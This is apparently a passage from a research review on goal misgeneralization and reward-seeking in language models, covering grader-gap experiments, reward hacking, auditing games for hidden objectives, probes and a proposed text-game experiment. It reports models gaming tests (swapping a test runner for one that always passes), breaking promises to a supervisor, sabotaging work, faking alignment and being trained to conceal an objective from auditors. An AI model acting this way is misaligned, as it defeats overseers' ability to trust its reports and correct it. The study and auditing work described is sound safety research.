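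Later alignment training had mixed effects. In a test that pressed the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of responses and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In the test where a high score blocked deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Even the drop in the first test is ambiguous, because the model may have found better reasons to behave well or may have stopped writing down the old ones. A model can also think about its grader without acting on those thoughts, so testing whether the grader influences its choices requires changing what the model believes about the grader.

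### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in 2026. They couldn't rely on stating the grader's preferences in a prompt, because models often treated such statements as signs of a test. One model sided with the user because it predicted that graders would reward that.

Instead, they used ordinary next-token training to fine-tune models on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, that presented a grader's preference as fact. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI systems respond, so a model could not learn the behaviour by imitation.

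One new belief would not have been enough. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain style of code, it may infer that users like it too and adopt the style for their sake. The documents therefore gave a second party the opposite preference. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model:

- The first copy learned that the grader prefers feature f and the other party prefers its opposite.
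- The second copy learned the reverse.

The grader gap is the difference between the two copies' behaviour:

grader gap = R(grader prefers f) − R(other party prefers f)

R is the share of a copy's responses that have feature f. The gap is 100 percentage points if the model always follows the grader, 0 if neither party affects its responses, and −100 if it always follows the other party. A feature that already appears in 95 percent of responses can't become much more common, so the researchers usually compared log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), instead of shares.

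The experiments began with three coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, because neither option is better. Each pairing set the grader's preference against users' preferences, those of OpenAI's leadership, or an invented European law. Each side of a pairing was covered in about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens.

The researchers first tested the method on copies of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, each fine-tuned to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap always favoured the party the copy was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the gap for the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues think this model had not learned well to please users, and they point out that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before they trained it. The documents about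 the grader may also have been more convincing than the others. A single gap is therefore hard to interpret, and a change in the gap between two versions of the same model is better evidence.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack rewards on programming tasks. This training raised the average gap on one style choice from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The difference is consistent with Redwood's earlier judgment that its training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The documents didn't mention any of the tricks these models had learned.

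### A promise to a supervisor

For the main experiment, Højmark and colleagues used four versions of o3 saved during the training that OpenAI had examined for metagaming. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each version and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap was larger in the late version than in the early one, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or the European law. The gap changed much less for pairs that didn't include the grader, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. The growth was uneven, and on one set of tasks about ethical dilemmas the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

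The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model needs a certain editing tool to finish a programming task, but to get the necessary permissions it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise, and the last two columns follow from those rates:

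| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Before the fine-tuning, the late version already broke the promise at about the 87 percent rate shown in the table, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. They made it honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, about falsifying a report to a regulator, also produced a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

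The gap may instead have grown because the late version remembered the documents better. On ten of the task sets, among the responses with the longest reasoning, about 11 percent of the late version's referred to the documents' content, compared with about 1 percent of the early version's. The average gap still grew when the researchers counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly. But this filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early version's responses on each of those ten sets, so better recall may account for a good part of the growth. The results also come from a single training run.

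How closely this resembles CoinRun depends on whether o3's rewards were correct. OpenAI reports that it observed very little successful reward hacking during this stretch of training. If it missed little, o3 learned to follow its grader mostly on tasks where the grader rewarded the right thing, much as the coin agents learned to run right on levels where the coin was at the right-hand end. It then stayed competent and followed the grader even when the grader no longer rewarded the right thing. In that case, o3 is the closest counterpart to the coin agents among reward-trained language models. But this part of the training included no safety tasks, so the rewards may not have depended on whether the model kept its promises. A model that learned "finish the task" from such rewards would have learned what they measured, even though its developers wanted more.

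The model's exact goal is also uncertain. It might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid being changed by further training. Either motive would produce the same grader gap. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people have not defined reward-seeking carefully enough, and that some similar motives are at least about as plausible.

### Does reward hacking make a model malicious?

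In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking could lead to much broader misbehaviour than following a grader. They first fine-tuned a model on documents that described ways to hack rewards, then trained it by reward on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, where such hacks worked. The model learned to hack, and it also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to be aligned. The hacking came from a flawed reward, but the training did not reward the other behaviours. They were unintended generalization, like the emergent misalignment that supervised fine-tuning can cause.

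Two later attempts on open models had different results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, repeated the experiment with versions of Olmo 3 and gpt-oss on programming contest problems. In 2026, another group trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning alone, without first describing any hacks to the models.

| Study | Documents about hacks first? | Training tasks | Broader misalignment |
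|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Real training tasks in programming | Strong on every test |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Contest problems with three possible hacks | Inconsistent, roughly 4–12% at most |
| Reinforcement learning alone | No | Varied, mostly software engineering | Almost none |

The models learned to hack in all three studies. In the third, gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. It also replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet on Anthropic's tests of misalignment, both models scored about the same as before training. The researchers then tried to provoke misalignment by instructing the models that cheating was evil and that they must never do it. Hacking declined briefly and then returned, but the models still didn't become malicious.

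The documents could explain the difference, but the Institute also used documents and its results were weak. A model that has read about reward hacking as a single kind of bad conduct may connect its own hacks with a malicious character, while a model that discovers the hacks for itself may not. The choice of model could matter too, although Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b both became broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples. Perhaps Anthropic's model had a more consistent character, so that a change in one setting spread to others.

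The variety of hacks is another possible explanation. A model that learns only a few might come to represent itself as a cheat, while one that learns dozens might pick up only the separate tricks. The third group doubted this because Anthropic's tasks were probably at least as varied as theirs. Their training may also have been too short, or too concentrated on programming to affect behaviour elsewhere. No study has varied these factors one at a time. Some earlier attempts reportedly failed and were never published, so the published successes may make the effect look more reliable than it is.

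OpenAI found no malicious character in o3 either. It ran some of Anthropic's tests during the same stretch of training, and the model gave no misaligned answers even though it was reasoning about graders more and more. A model can therefore pay more attention to its grader without becoming generally hostile.

The third group also found limits to reward-seeking. Their models hacked unfamiliar tasks more often than before, but only when the trick was fairly obvious. In a maze game, a model could find and exploit the file that calculated its reward. It seldom looked, but when it did, it usually exploited the file. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of methods rather than a general drive for reward. Differences between the tests may explain why this seems to conflict with the 86-point gap that Højmark and colleagues measured in a similarly trained gpt-oss-120b. In their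 coding-style test, the model already knew what the grader preferred and lost nothing by complying, whereas in the maze it had to search for a way to exploit the reward. A model can therefore follow its grader's preferences when doing so is easy and still make little effort to find out how to earn more reward.

### Alice and Bob

All these experiments leave open how reward training could turn a correct reward into a wrong goal. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, propose that it may choose among behaviours that the model already has. They describe the model as a mixture:

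π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ · πᵢ(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, each πᵢ is a policy that may behave differently on different kinds of prompt, and wᵢ is the probability that the model uses πᵢ. The wᵢ add up to 1. If policy πᵢ earns an average reward of rᵢ on the training prompts, the model's average reward is J = Σ wᵢ · rᵢ.

The researchers then suppose that training changes only the weight on each policy, not the policies themselves. They prove that the weight on every policy with less than the highest training reward shrinks towards zero, which they call concentration. This happens regardless of how the surviving policies behave on other prompts. They also prove that when several policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with the most weight increases its lead.

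To see why, write each weight as wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σ e^(ηⱼ), where training adjusts the scores η. Each score then changes at the rate wᵢ · (rᵢ − J). Two tied policies have the same rᵢ − J, so the one with the larger weight has the faster-growing score. Suppose a model starts with these weights, and that right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0:

| Policy | Weight at the start | When wrong answers have fallen to 1% |
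|---|---|---|
| Right answers by following a proxy | 50% | 85% |
| Right answers by pursuing the intended goal | 25% | 14% |
| Wrong answers | 25% | 1% |

The intended policy becomes less common relative to the proxy even though it earns full reward every time. Under the formula from Hou and colleagues, which includes a penalty that this calculation omits, the proxy would have stayed exactly twice as common as the intended policy. The calculation is also simplified because real training changes the policies themselves, not only the choice between them.

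Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model. They began each multiple-choice science question with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of responses from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice gives her name, answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions. Bob gives his name too, but refuses A questions and answers B questions correctly. The fine-tuned model responded as each character about half the time.

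They then trained it by reward on A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model soon responded as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to 0. The A and B questions differed only in their label, so the model still had the knowledge it needed to answer B questions. Training on B questions instead led the model to respond as Bob and reduced its accuracy on A questions to 0.

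The effect also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and when the two sets differed in the kind of question instead of the label. In another version, where one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, the model still refused most of the questions it had not trained on but occasionally answered one correctly.

A larger version had six labels and 20 policies. Each policy answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest. Reward training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered all three. Accuracy rose to about 60 percent on those labels and fell to zero on the others.

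In a third version, the labels were years. One policy answered questions up to 2024, another up to 2025 and another up to 2026. The researchers trained the model on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions, much as a developer might keep retraining a model on recent work. Each round fixed the failure on questions from the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

These cases show that a correct reward and a good training score don't guarantee the intended behaviour elsewhere, even when the model is capable of it. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately built in the failure. No policy in the first mixture answered both A and B questions, so reward training couldn't select one that did. Likewise, none of the year policies answered questions from 2027. If the mixture had included a policy that answered everything, it would have tied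 with Alice on A questions, and the outcome would have depended on which of the two started with more weight.

A pretrained model may or may not resemble such a mixture. Pretraining text does describe both people who do a job well for its own sake and people who work for the grade, and the two kinds of behaviour would earn the same reward on tasks with a correct grader. If the mixture account holds for real models, reward training would favour whichever behaviour was more common at the start.

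## Can measurements inside a network show which feature it follows?

Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agents' proxy, but experimenters can't always build an example that separates a language model's proxy from the intended goal. They may not have thought of the proxy, or the model may recognize the example as a test. Even when a quirk is visible, its cause may be unclear. A model that puts chocolate in every recipe may have picked up the habit from its training examples, or it may add chocolate because it has learned that graders like it. The recipes would look the same either way, but only a model that follows graders would change them if given evidence that graders' tastes had changed.

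For every input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations, which researchers can read and overwrite while the network runs. If two goals lead to the same behaviour through different calculations, the activations might show which goal the network has learned.

### Decodable, active or used

Take again the assistant that should refuse harmful requests but may have learned to refuse requests with swear words. Researchers could gather three grades of evidence about the feature "contains a swear word":

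- The feature is decodable if they can tell from the activations whether a request contains a swear word.
- It is active if the activations that stand for it are high when the assistant refuses.
- It is used if changing those activations, and nothing else, changes whether the assistant refuses.

The standard tool for decoding is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write a linear probe as

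q(z) = ⟨z, v⟩ + b

Here z is the list of activations, v is a direction (a list of weights, one per activation), ⟨z, v⟩ is the weighted sum of the activations, and b is a constant. A high score q means the feature is probably present.

A successful probe reveals little about goals. An assistant with exactly the intended goal would also carry information about the swear word, because it has to understand the request. Fel and colleagues add that a model must recognize harm to refuse a harmful request, and that a model screening job applications could represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it.

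A probe also finds only the features that researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder can find others. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers work out what each feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

A feature may be active but have little effect on the network's output. *SALVE* (2025) describes a "tower" feature in an image classifier that was often active for pictures of churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. When the researchers suppressed it, the classifier got worse at recognizing petrol pumps but hardly any worse at recognizing churches, which it could also identify by features such as steeples and stained glass.

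That experiment is an example of steering, in which researchers raise or lower a feature's activations and observe how the behaviour changes. Steering gives the strongest of the three grades of evidence, but only with good controls. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends, among other controls, testing a change of the same size in a random direction, because any large enough change can disrupt a network. Features can also overlap, which *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) argues makes it hard to change one in isolation. Consistent with this, suppressing the tower feature slightly improved the classifier's accuracy on chain saws.

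### Inside the mouse's network

The network that controls the mouse in the cheese mazes is small enough to study in this way. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During its training, the cheese could lie anywhere in a 5-by-5 region in the top right corner. Networks trained with a 1-by-1 or 2-by-2 region did not pursue cheese outside the corner, but this one often did. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged.

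Three distances in the maze correctly predicted, in 82.4 percent of cases, whether the mouse would reach the cheese. It was more likely to succeed when the cheese was near the fork. Straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, although only steps should matter to a mouse that has to walk around walls. The researchers conclude that the network had at least two goals and that the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

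About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used them, they ran it on one maze but replaced the values in the 11 channels with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable move at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. If the channels had carried only the cheese's position, the second figure should have been close to zero.

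A broader measure gave weaker results. The researchers averaged the change in the mouse's move probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

By this measure, the cheese's position accounts for less than a third of the cheese channels' effect. Mini and colleagues acknowledge this is less than they would have expected, though an average over all squares can hide a large change at the few squares where the routes divide.

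They then edited the channels directly. Setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value often made the mouse walk to the matching place in the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure how well this worked for every possible target, they removed the cheese and calculated

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

where n is the number of steps on the shortest route to the target and pᵢ is the probability of the right move at step i. In 13-by-13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With a constant probability of 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1 percent of the time, and with 0.695 about 3 percent, though it could still arrive after a detour. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to steer it to. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit,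 so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

These edits are good evidence that the network used the position of the cheese, the intended goal. The evidence that it used the corner, the proxy, is weaker. The researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze altered to have a path to the extreme top right, then subtracted the activations recorded in the original maze. Adding this difference made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely. Subtracting a similar difference for the cheese made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese, and adding it had no effect.

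Subtracting the cheese difference usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The edit may therefore have changed what the network detected in the maze rather than how strongly cheese influenced its actions. The answer may also depend on which part of the network is measured, since the actor and the critic in the CoinRun agents had learned different proxies.

### An audit for a hidden objective

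Mini and colleagues knew what they were looking for and could compare the activations with a map of the maze. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether people could find a language model's objective without being told what it was. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how one group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and four other teams investigated it.

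The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning and reward training to teach the model to exploit 47 of these errors. It also began to exploit the other five, although no example had taught it to.

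It also exploited new errors described in a news article in its prompt, and did so more often when the article was about reward models than about other judges, such as academic reviewers. This comparison resembles the grader gap and is the main evidence that the model had learned an objective and not just 47 habits. A copy that was not trained on the documents showed much less of this behaviour. Finally, the researchers trained the model to conceal its objective when questioned.

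Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, which included the invented documents. The documents made up 0.01 percent of 4.5 million text sequences, or about 450. The fourth team could only send the model prompts. The table shows how long each team needed to discover that the model had learned about errors in reward models:

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
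|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | A sparse-autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Features, and replies that the team had begun for the model | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Replies that the team had begun for the model, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Nothing: the team did not find the objective | More than 70 |

One researcher solved the problem for team 1 by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and going through the features that were active at the sentence's full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about errors in reward models. Among the training texts, it was most active on the invented documents. Team 3 instead started the model's reply with a note about what it should remember not to mention. Some continuations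 named reward models and a fictional Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for.

Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler method than sparse autoencoders would also have worked. They used a small, separate language model to rank texts by how similar their meaning was to team 1's sentence, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search did not use the audited model, so it could not have revealed anything the model was hiding. The feature might likewise have responded only to the subject of AI behaviour.

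Other results do suggest that the features contained information about the model itself. When the search started from an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate, the features led to the documents, but the similarity search usually failed. In 100 ordinary conversations, two features related to reward-model errors were also active on more than 90 percent of the markers that open the assistant's turn, even though nobody had mentioned reward models.

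The evidence that the model used these features is less clear. Steering with them changed the probability of the odd behaviours, but for some behaviours, strengthening the feature made the behaviour less likely, and the researchers could not explain why. The features stood out reliably only when the researchers made large changes and ignored the direction of the effect. The game also can't establish which method is best, because it had only four teams, and they differed in size and background.

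### Copies with known secrets

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on the openly available Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents. They replaced the later stages with direct preference optimization on pairs of responses, one of which exploited more of the errors than the other. The resulting model also exploited the held-out errors. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses alone made the model exploit those errors less often than before, though they suspect a flaw in how they filtered the examples.

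Two methods that had extracted hidden information from Anthropic's Claude model, in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of attempts, almost never worked on the retrained Llama. But a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama, which had never processed the invented documents, contained a feature that was active when the retrained Llama cited a country's population for no reason, wrote needless decimal places or recommended a film. It was also active on the documents about reward-model errors.

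In the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and also to text about machine learning, so this result is less impressive than it would be if the feature stood for "what reward models like". The researchers did not test whether changing the feature changed the model's behaviour. They also ran no auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team. We can also be less certain that their model had the general objective. When its prompt described new errors, it exploited those of reward models only slightly more often than those of other judges, and the difference could have been chance.

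In both experiments, documents spelled out the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters using 56 models trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, others from example conversations. The models were also trained not to confess their behaviour, some more strongly than others. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. On the document-trained models with milder training against confession, tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the matching models trained on conversations, the agent succeeded about 34 percent of the time with or without those tools. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools slightly lowered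 its success.

The agent did best, at 58 percent overall, with a tool that used a helper model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. The agent sometimes failed even when a tool showed it the right feature. One audited model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

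A proxy that a model learned from a coincidence in its training data would probably be harder to find than any of these behaviours, because no document would describe it and no separate round of training would have put it there. *AuditBench* cites evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a proxy from ordinary training could have a more diffuse origin. High success rates on implanted objectives therefore can't be used to estimate success rates on natural ones.

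### Removing a feature

Researchers who find a proxy inside a model can try to remove it. One common test is Bias in Bios, in which a classifier has to identify people's professions from short biographies, and gender is a misleading clue. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found that some influential features responded to medical or academic terms, while others detected the word "he" or women's names. That paper and *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) both use a method called SHIFT, in which researchers switch off the features they judge irrelevant to the task. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a faster variant that identified professions about as well as SHIFT. The variant's answers revealed a person's gender at a rate close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

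In concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers find the direction that represents an unwanted concept and delete it from the activations while the model trains. The model can't lower its loss by relying on that direction, so it has to fit the training examples in another way. The method may help when the examples fit two lessons and developers can name the one they don't want. Inoculation prompting has a similar purpose but works through the text of the prompt.

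Blocking a model's features can improve or worsen its predictions, depending on which features are blocked. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on medical text while blocking a set of its features. Blocking features that reflected artifacts in the records improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

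Fel and colleagues went further and removed every separating example from the training data. They trained an image network to distinguish waterbirds from land birds on 2,066 pictures in which every waterbird was in front of water and every land bird in front of land. Nothing in the labels favoured the bird over the background. The researchers added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · average of ⟨∇s(z), v⟩²

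Here s is the network's score for a class, v is the direction that represents the background, and ⟨∇s(z), v⟩ measures how much the score changes when the activations move slightly in that direction. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the network doesn't use the background to compute the score, even if its activations still represent the background.

The researchers scored each network by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. Ordinary training reached 51.6 percent, while training with this penalty or one of several variants reached 93 to 97.7 percent. To find the direction v, they used pictures of 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without labels for the kind of bird. The method therefore doesn't need labelled separating examples, but its users have to know what the proxy is and be able to vary it.

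A network trained with the simplest penalty no longer relied on the background, but a probe could still decode the background from it almost perfectly. This is direct evidence that a network can represent a proxy without following it.

A probe can also fail to detect a feature that is still there. When the researchers kept the penalty on a fixed direction, the network came to represent the background along a different one, so they had to update the penalized direction regularly. In another test, they used LEACE to erase the background from a middle layer. A newly trained linear probe then scored only 0.59 at that layer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a more flexible probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later.

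The group also applied penalties based on internal features to language models with up to 32 billion weights. In preference tuning, this made models less likely to flatter users, without changing the preference data. In reward training, it suppressed reward hacking while the models still did the task honestly. But when the training updates could also change the probe's reading directly, the original probe became much less reliable, and the researchers had to train a new one on the altered model. If a developer used one probe both to train a model and to check it, a low reading could mean either that the hacking had stopped or that the probe no longer detected it.

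## What experiment would give evidence either way?

The coin agents started from random weights and learned by reward, while later comparisons of training methods mostly started from pretrained language models. Nobody seems to have trained networks on a single task from both starting points, using both reward and next-token prediction, so it is hard to tell whether the starting point or the training method accounts for a difference between the agents and language models. A laboratory could find out by testing all four combinations on a text version of the coin game.

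### A coin game in words

Each level is a building of 12 to 20 rooms. At every step the network receives a short description, such as "You are in a stone hall. Doors lead north and east. The lantern is beyond the north door." It outputs one of seven commands: north, south, east, west, jump, unlock or wait. Pits, locked doors and a wandering guard make the levels hard enough to require skill. Entering the room with the lantern earns a reward of 1 and ends the level. In ordinary training levels, that room is always at the east end of the building.

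The intended goal is to reach the lantern, and the proxy is to reach the east end. In a separating level, the lantern is not at the east end.

The object in each level would be a lantern rather than a coin, because base models have probably read about CoinRun and its coin. In half of the training runs, a bell at the north end would replace the lantern at the east end, in case a model already favours the word "east". The network could output only the seven commands, because a network with random weights would otherwise produce gibberish and never earn a reward. There would be no command for picking up the lantern, because writing the word "lantern" at the end of every level would give the network extra practice at attending to it.

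For next-token training, a program plays the levels by taking the shortest route to the lantern, and the network learns to predict the program's commands. If the lantern is always at the east end, a program that headed for the east end would produce the same commands.

The descriptions in the main version never state the aim, but a second version starts every level with "You win by reaching the lantern." A network that starts from random weights can learn nothing from a sentence that never changes, but a base model may already understand it. If the base model still heads for the east end, we can't explain this as a reasonable guess about an unstated aim.

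### Four versions of one network

Crossing the two starting points with the two methods gives four cells:

| Starting point | Next-token training on expert play | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Isolates the training objective | Repeats the coin experiment in text |
| Base model | Resembles supervised fine-tuning | Resembles reward training of a language model |

All four networks have the same design, with perhaps a billion weights, and train on the same 100,000 levels. The network in the top left cell differs from the one in the top right, the coin experiment, only in how it learns, so comparing them isolates the effect of the training objective. Neither network is pretrained.

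Even this comparison changes both the training objective and the rooms the network learns from. The expert's records cover only rooms that an expert enters, while a reward-trained network also learns from its own wrong turns. A fifth network could separate the two effects. It would learn to predict the right command, as written down by the program, for every room the reward-trained network had visited. If it then behaved like the reward-trained network, the choice of rooms would explain the difference, and if it behaved like the top left network, the objective would explain it.

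Within each cell, the share of separating levels would be 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent, with ten random seeds for each share, for a total of 240 training runs. The laboratory would also train a few networks on separating levels alone to show the best score to expect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed such a reference because some of their test mazes had no solution. They also found that much longer training made agents slightly less likely to pursue the proxy goal in their dish game, so the laboratory should test each network at several points in training.

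Ten seeds run from the same base model share its pretraining, so they show only how much the later training varies. The laboratory would need at least two or three different base models to say much about pretrained models in general.

One existing experiment resembles the bottom right cell. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training language models with a reward that coincided with the position of an answer. The researchers tried to induce goal misgeneralization and consider the coin experiment similar to theirs. The training separated the models' choices from their written reasoning and also changed their behaviour on data outside the training set. The paper mentions that language models often favour certain answer positions without such training, so the laboratory should record how often each base model answers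 "east" in the lantern game before training begins.

### Was the proxy easier to learn?

The coin experiments had no independent measure of how easy the proxy was to learn compared with the intended goal, but the lantern game allows one. Before the main runs, the laboratory trains some networks to reach the lantern and others to reach the east end, using levels in which the two are always apart. It then counts how many levels each network needs before it succeeds 90 percent of the time.

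Suppose a network with random weights needs 2,000 levels to learn to go to the east end and 20,000 to learn to go to the lantern. The proxy is then much easier to learn, so it would be informative if such a network learned to go to the lantern anyway in the main experiment. A base model might need 500 levels for either, because it has already learned what a lantern is. If it then went to the lantern, that would be weak evidence that language models tend not to learn proxies, because this proxy was no easier to learn than the goal.

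The laboratory can adjust the difficulty by describing the lantern's position less directly, for example by naming its room so that the network has to work out which door leads there. With some trial and error, the laboratory could give the proxy a similar advantage in all four cells. It would also be worth keeping the version in which the lantern and the proxy are equally easy for the base model, because pretraining may protect models by removing the proxy's advantage.

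### What counts as skill, and what counts as failure

A network that cannot play the game has no goal to misgeneralize, so the laboratory tests skill in two ways. The first test uses new buildings with the lantern in its usual place, where a network should succeed at least 90 percent of the time. The second checks whether a network that ignores a moved lantern could have reached it. The laboratory fine-tunes a copy of the network on separating levels and counts how many levels it needs to learn to reach the lantern. If the copy needs fewer than a tenth as many as a network starting from random weights, the original network already had most of the ability. Shah and colleagues' definition suggests this second test.

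The laboratory also has to decide how badly a network must do at the intended goal to count as failing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that, in the founding papers, Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal-directedness but not "low reward", and Shah and colleagues gave no general reference value. A reasonable rule would be that a network fails if it reaches the lantern in fewer than half as many separating levels as the reference network does. Choosing the threshold before seeing any results matters more than its exact value.

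Brown and Young treat goal generalization as the problem of predicting from an agent's training how it will behave in new situations. The laboratory could also name the proxy in advance and publish its prediction for each cell. If it named the proxy only after seeing the results, it could nearly always find some simple rule that fitted them.

### Giving up the lantern

A network can reach the east end because it is trying to get there or because it has a habit of answering "east". Putting something in its way separates the two. The laboratory could use two kinds of test level, one with the lantern in a side room on the way east, and one with a permanently locked east door and another route that begins by going west:

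| What the network learned | Lantern in a side room | East door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the lantern | Turns off to the lantern | Goes wherever the lantern is |
| Reach the east end | Walks past the lantern | Goes west, then round to the east end |
| Answer "east" whenever possible | Walks past the lantern | Stays at the locked door |
| Nothing (it guesses) | Turns off about half the time | Seldom finds the way round |

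The first test can't distinguish a goal from a habit, so the second is essential. The most demanding level combines them by making the way round lead past the lantern's door. The laboratory can make that route 2, 6 or 12 rooms longer than the walk to the lantern. A reward-trained network that still goes to the east end gives up a reward it could have had almost immediately. A network trained on expert play has no reward to give up, but the expert always took the shortest route to the lantern, so the records contain nothing like a long detour past it.

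Varying the distance also reveals mixed goals. A network might take the lantern when the east end is far away and ignore it when the east end is near. Distance similarly affected whether the maze-solving mouse went to the cheese or the corner. The experimenter would then have to report how strongly each goal influences the network's choices.

These levels test a network's behaviour, and a program can score them by recording which room the network enters. Testing how a network's belief about its grader affects its behaviour requires the grader-gap design, and finding out how a network represents the east end requires measuring its activations.

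### Reading the results

If the networks are skilled and the proxy was easier to learn in every cell, the main patterns would have these meanings:

| Networks that follow the proxy when separating levels are rare | What this would show |
|---|---|
| All four | The failure carries over, and needs neither reward nor random weights |
| Only those that started from random weights | Pretraining protects against it, whichever method follows |
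| Only those trained by reward | Reward training is responsible, so next-token training carries less risk |
| Only the one with random weights and reward | Evidence against transfer, since either change is enough to prevent it |
| Only those trained on expert play | Fixed records encourage the proxy more than trial and error does |
| Only those that started as base models | Something learned in pretraining encourages the proxy |
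| None | The text game did not reproduce the original failure, so it says nothing about transfer |

With no separating levels, the first pattern is quite likely, because nothing in training counts against the proxy. The share of separating levels at which each network switches to the lantern would be more informative. If the reward-trained network that started from random weights needed 10 percent and the fine-tuned base model only 0.1 percent, the failure would carry over, but mainly when the proxy and the lantern coincide in almost every training level.

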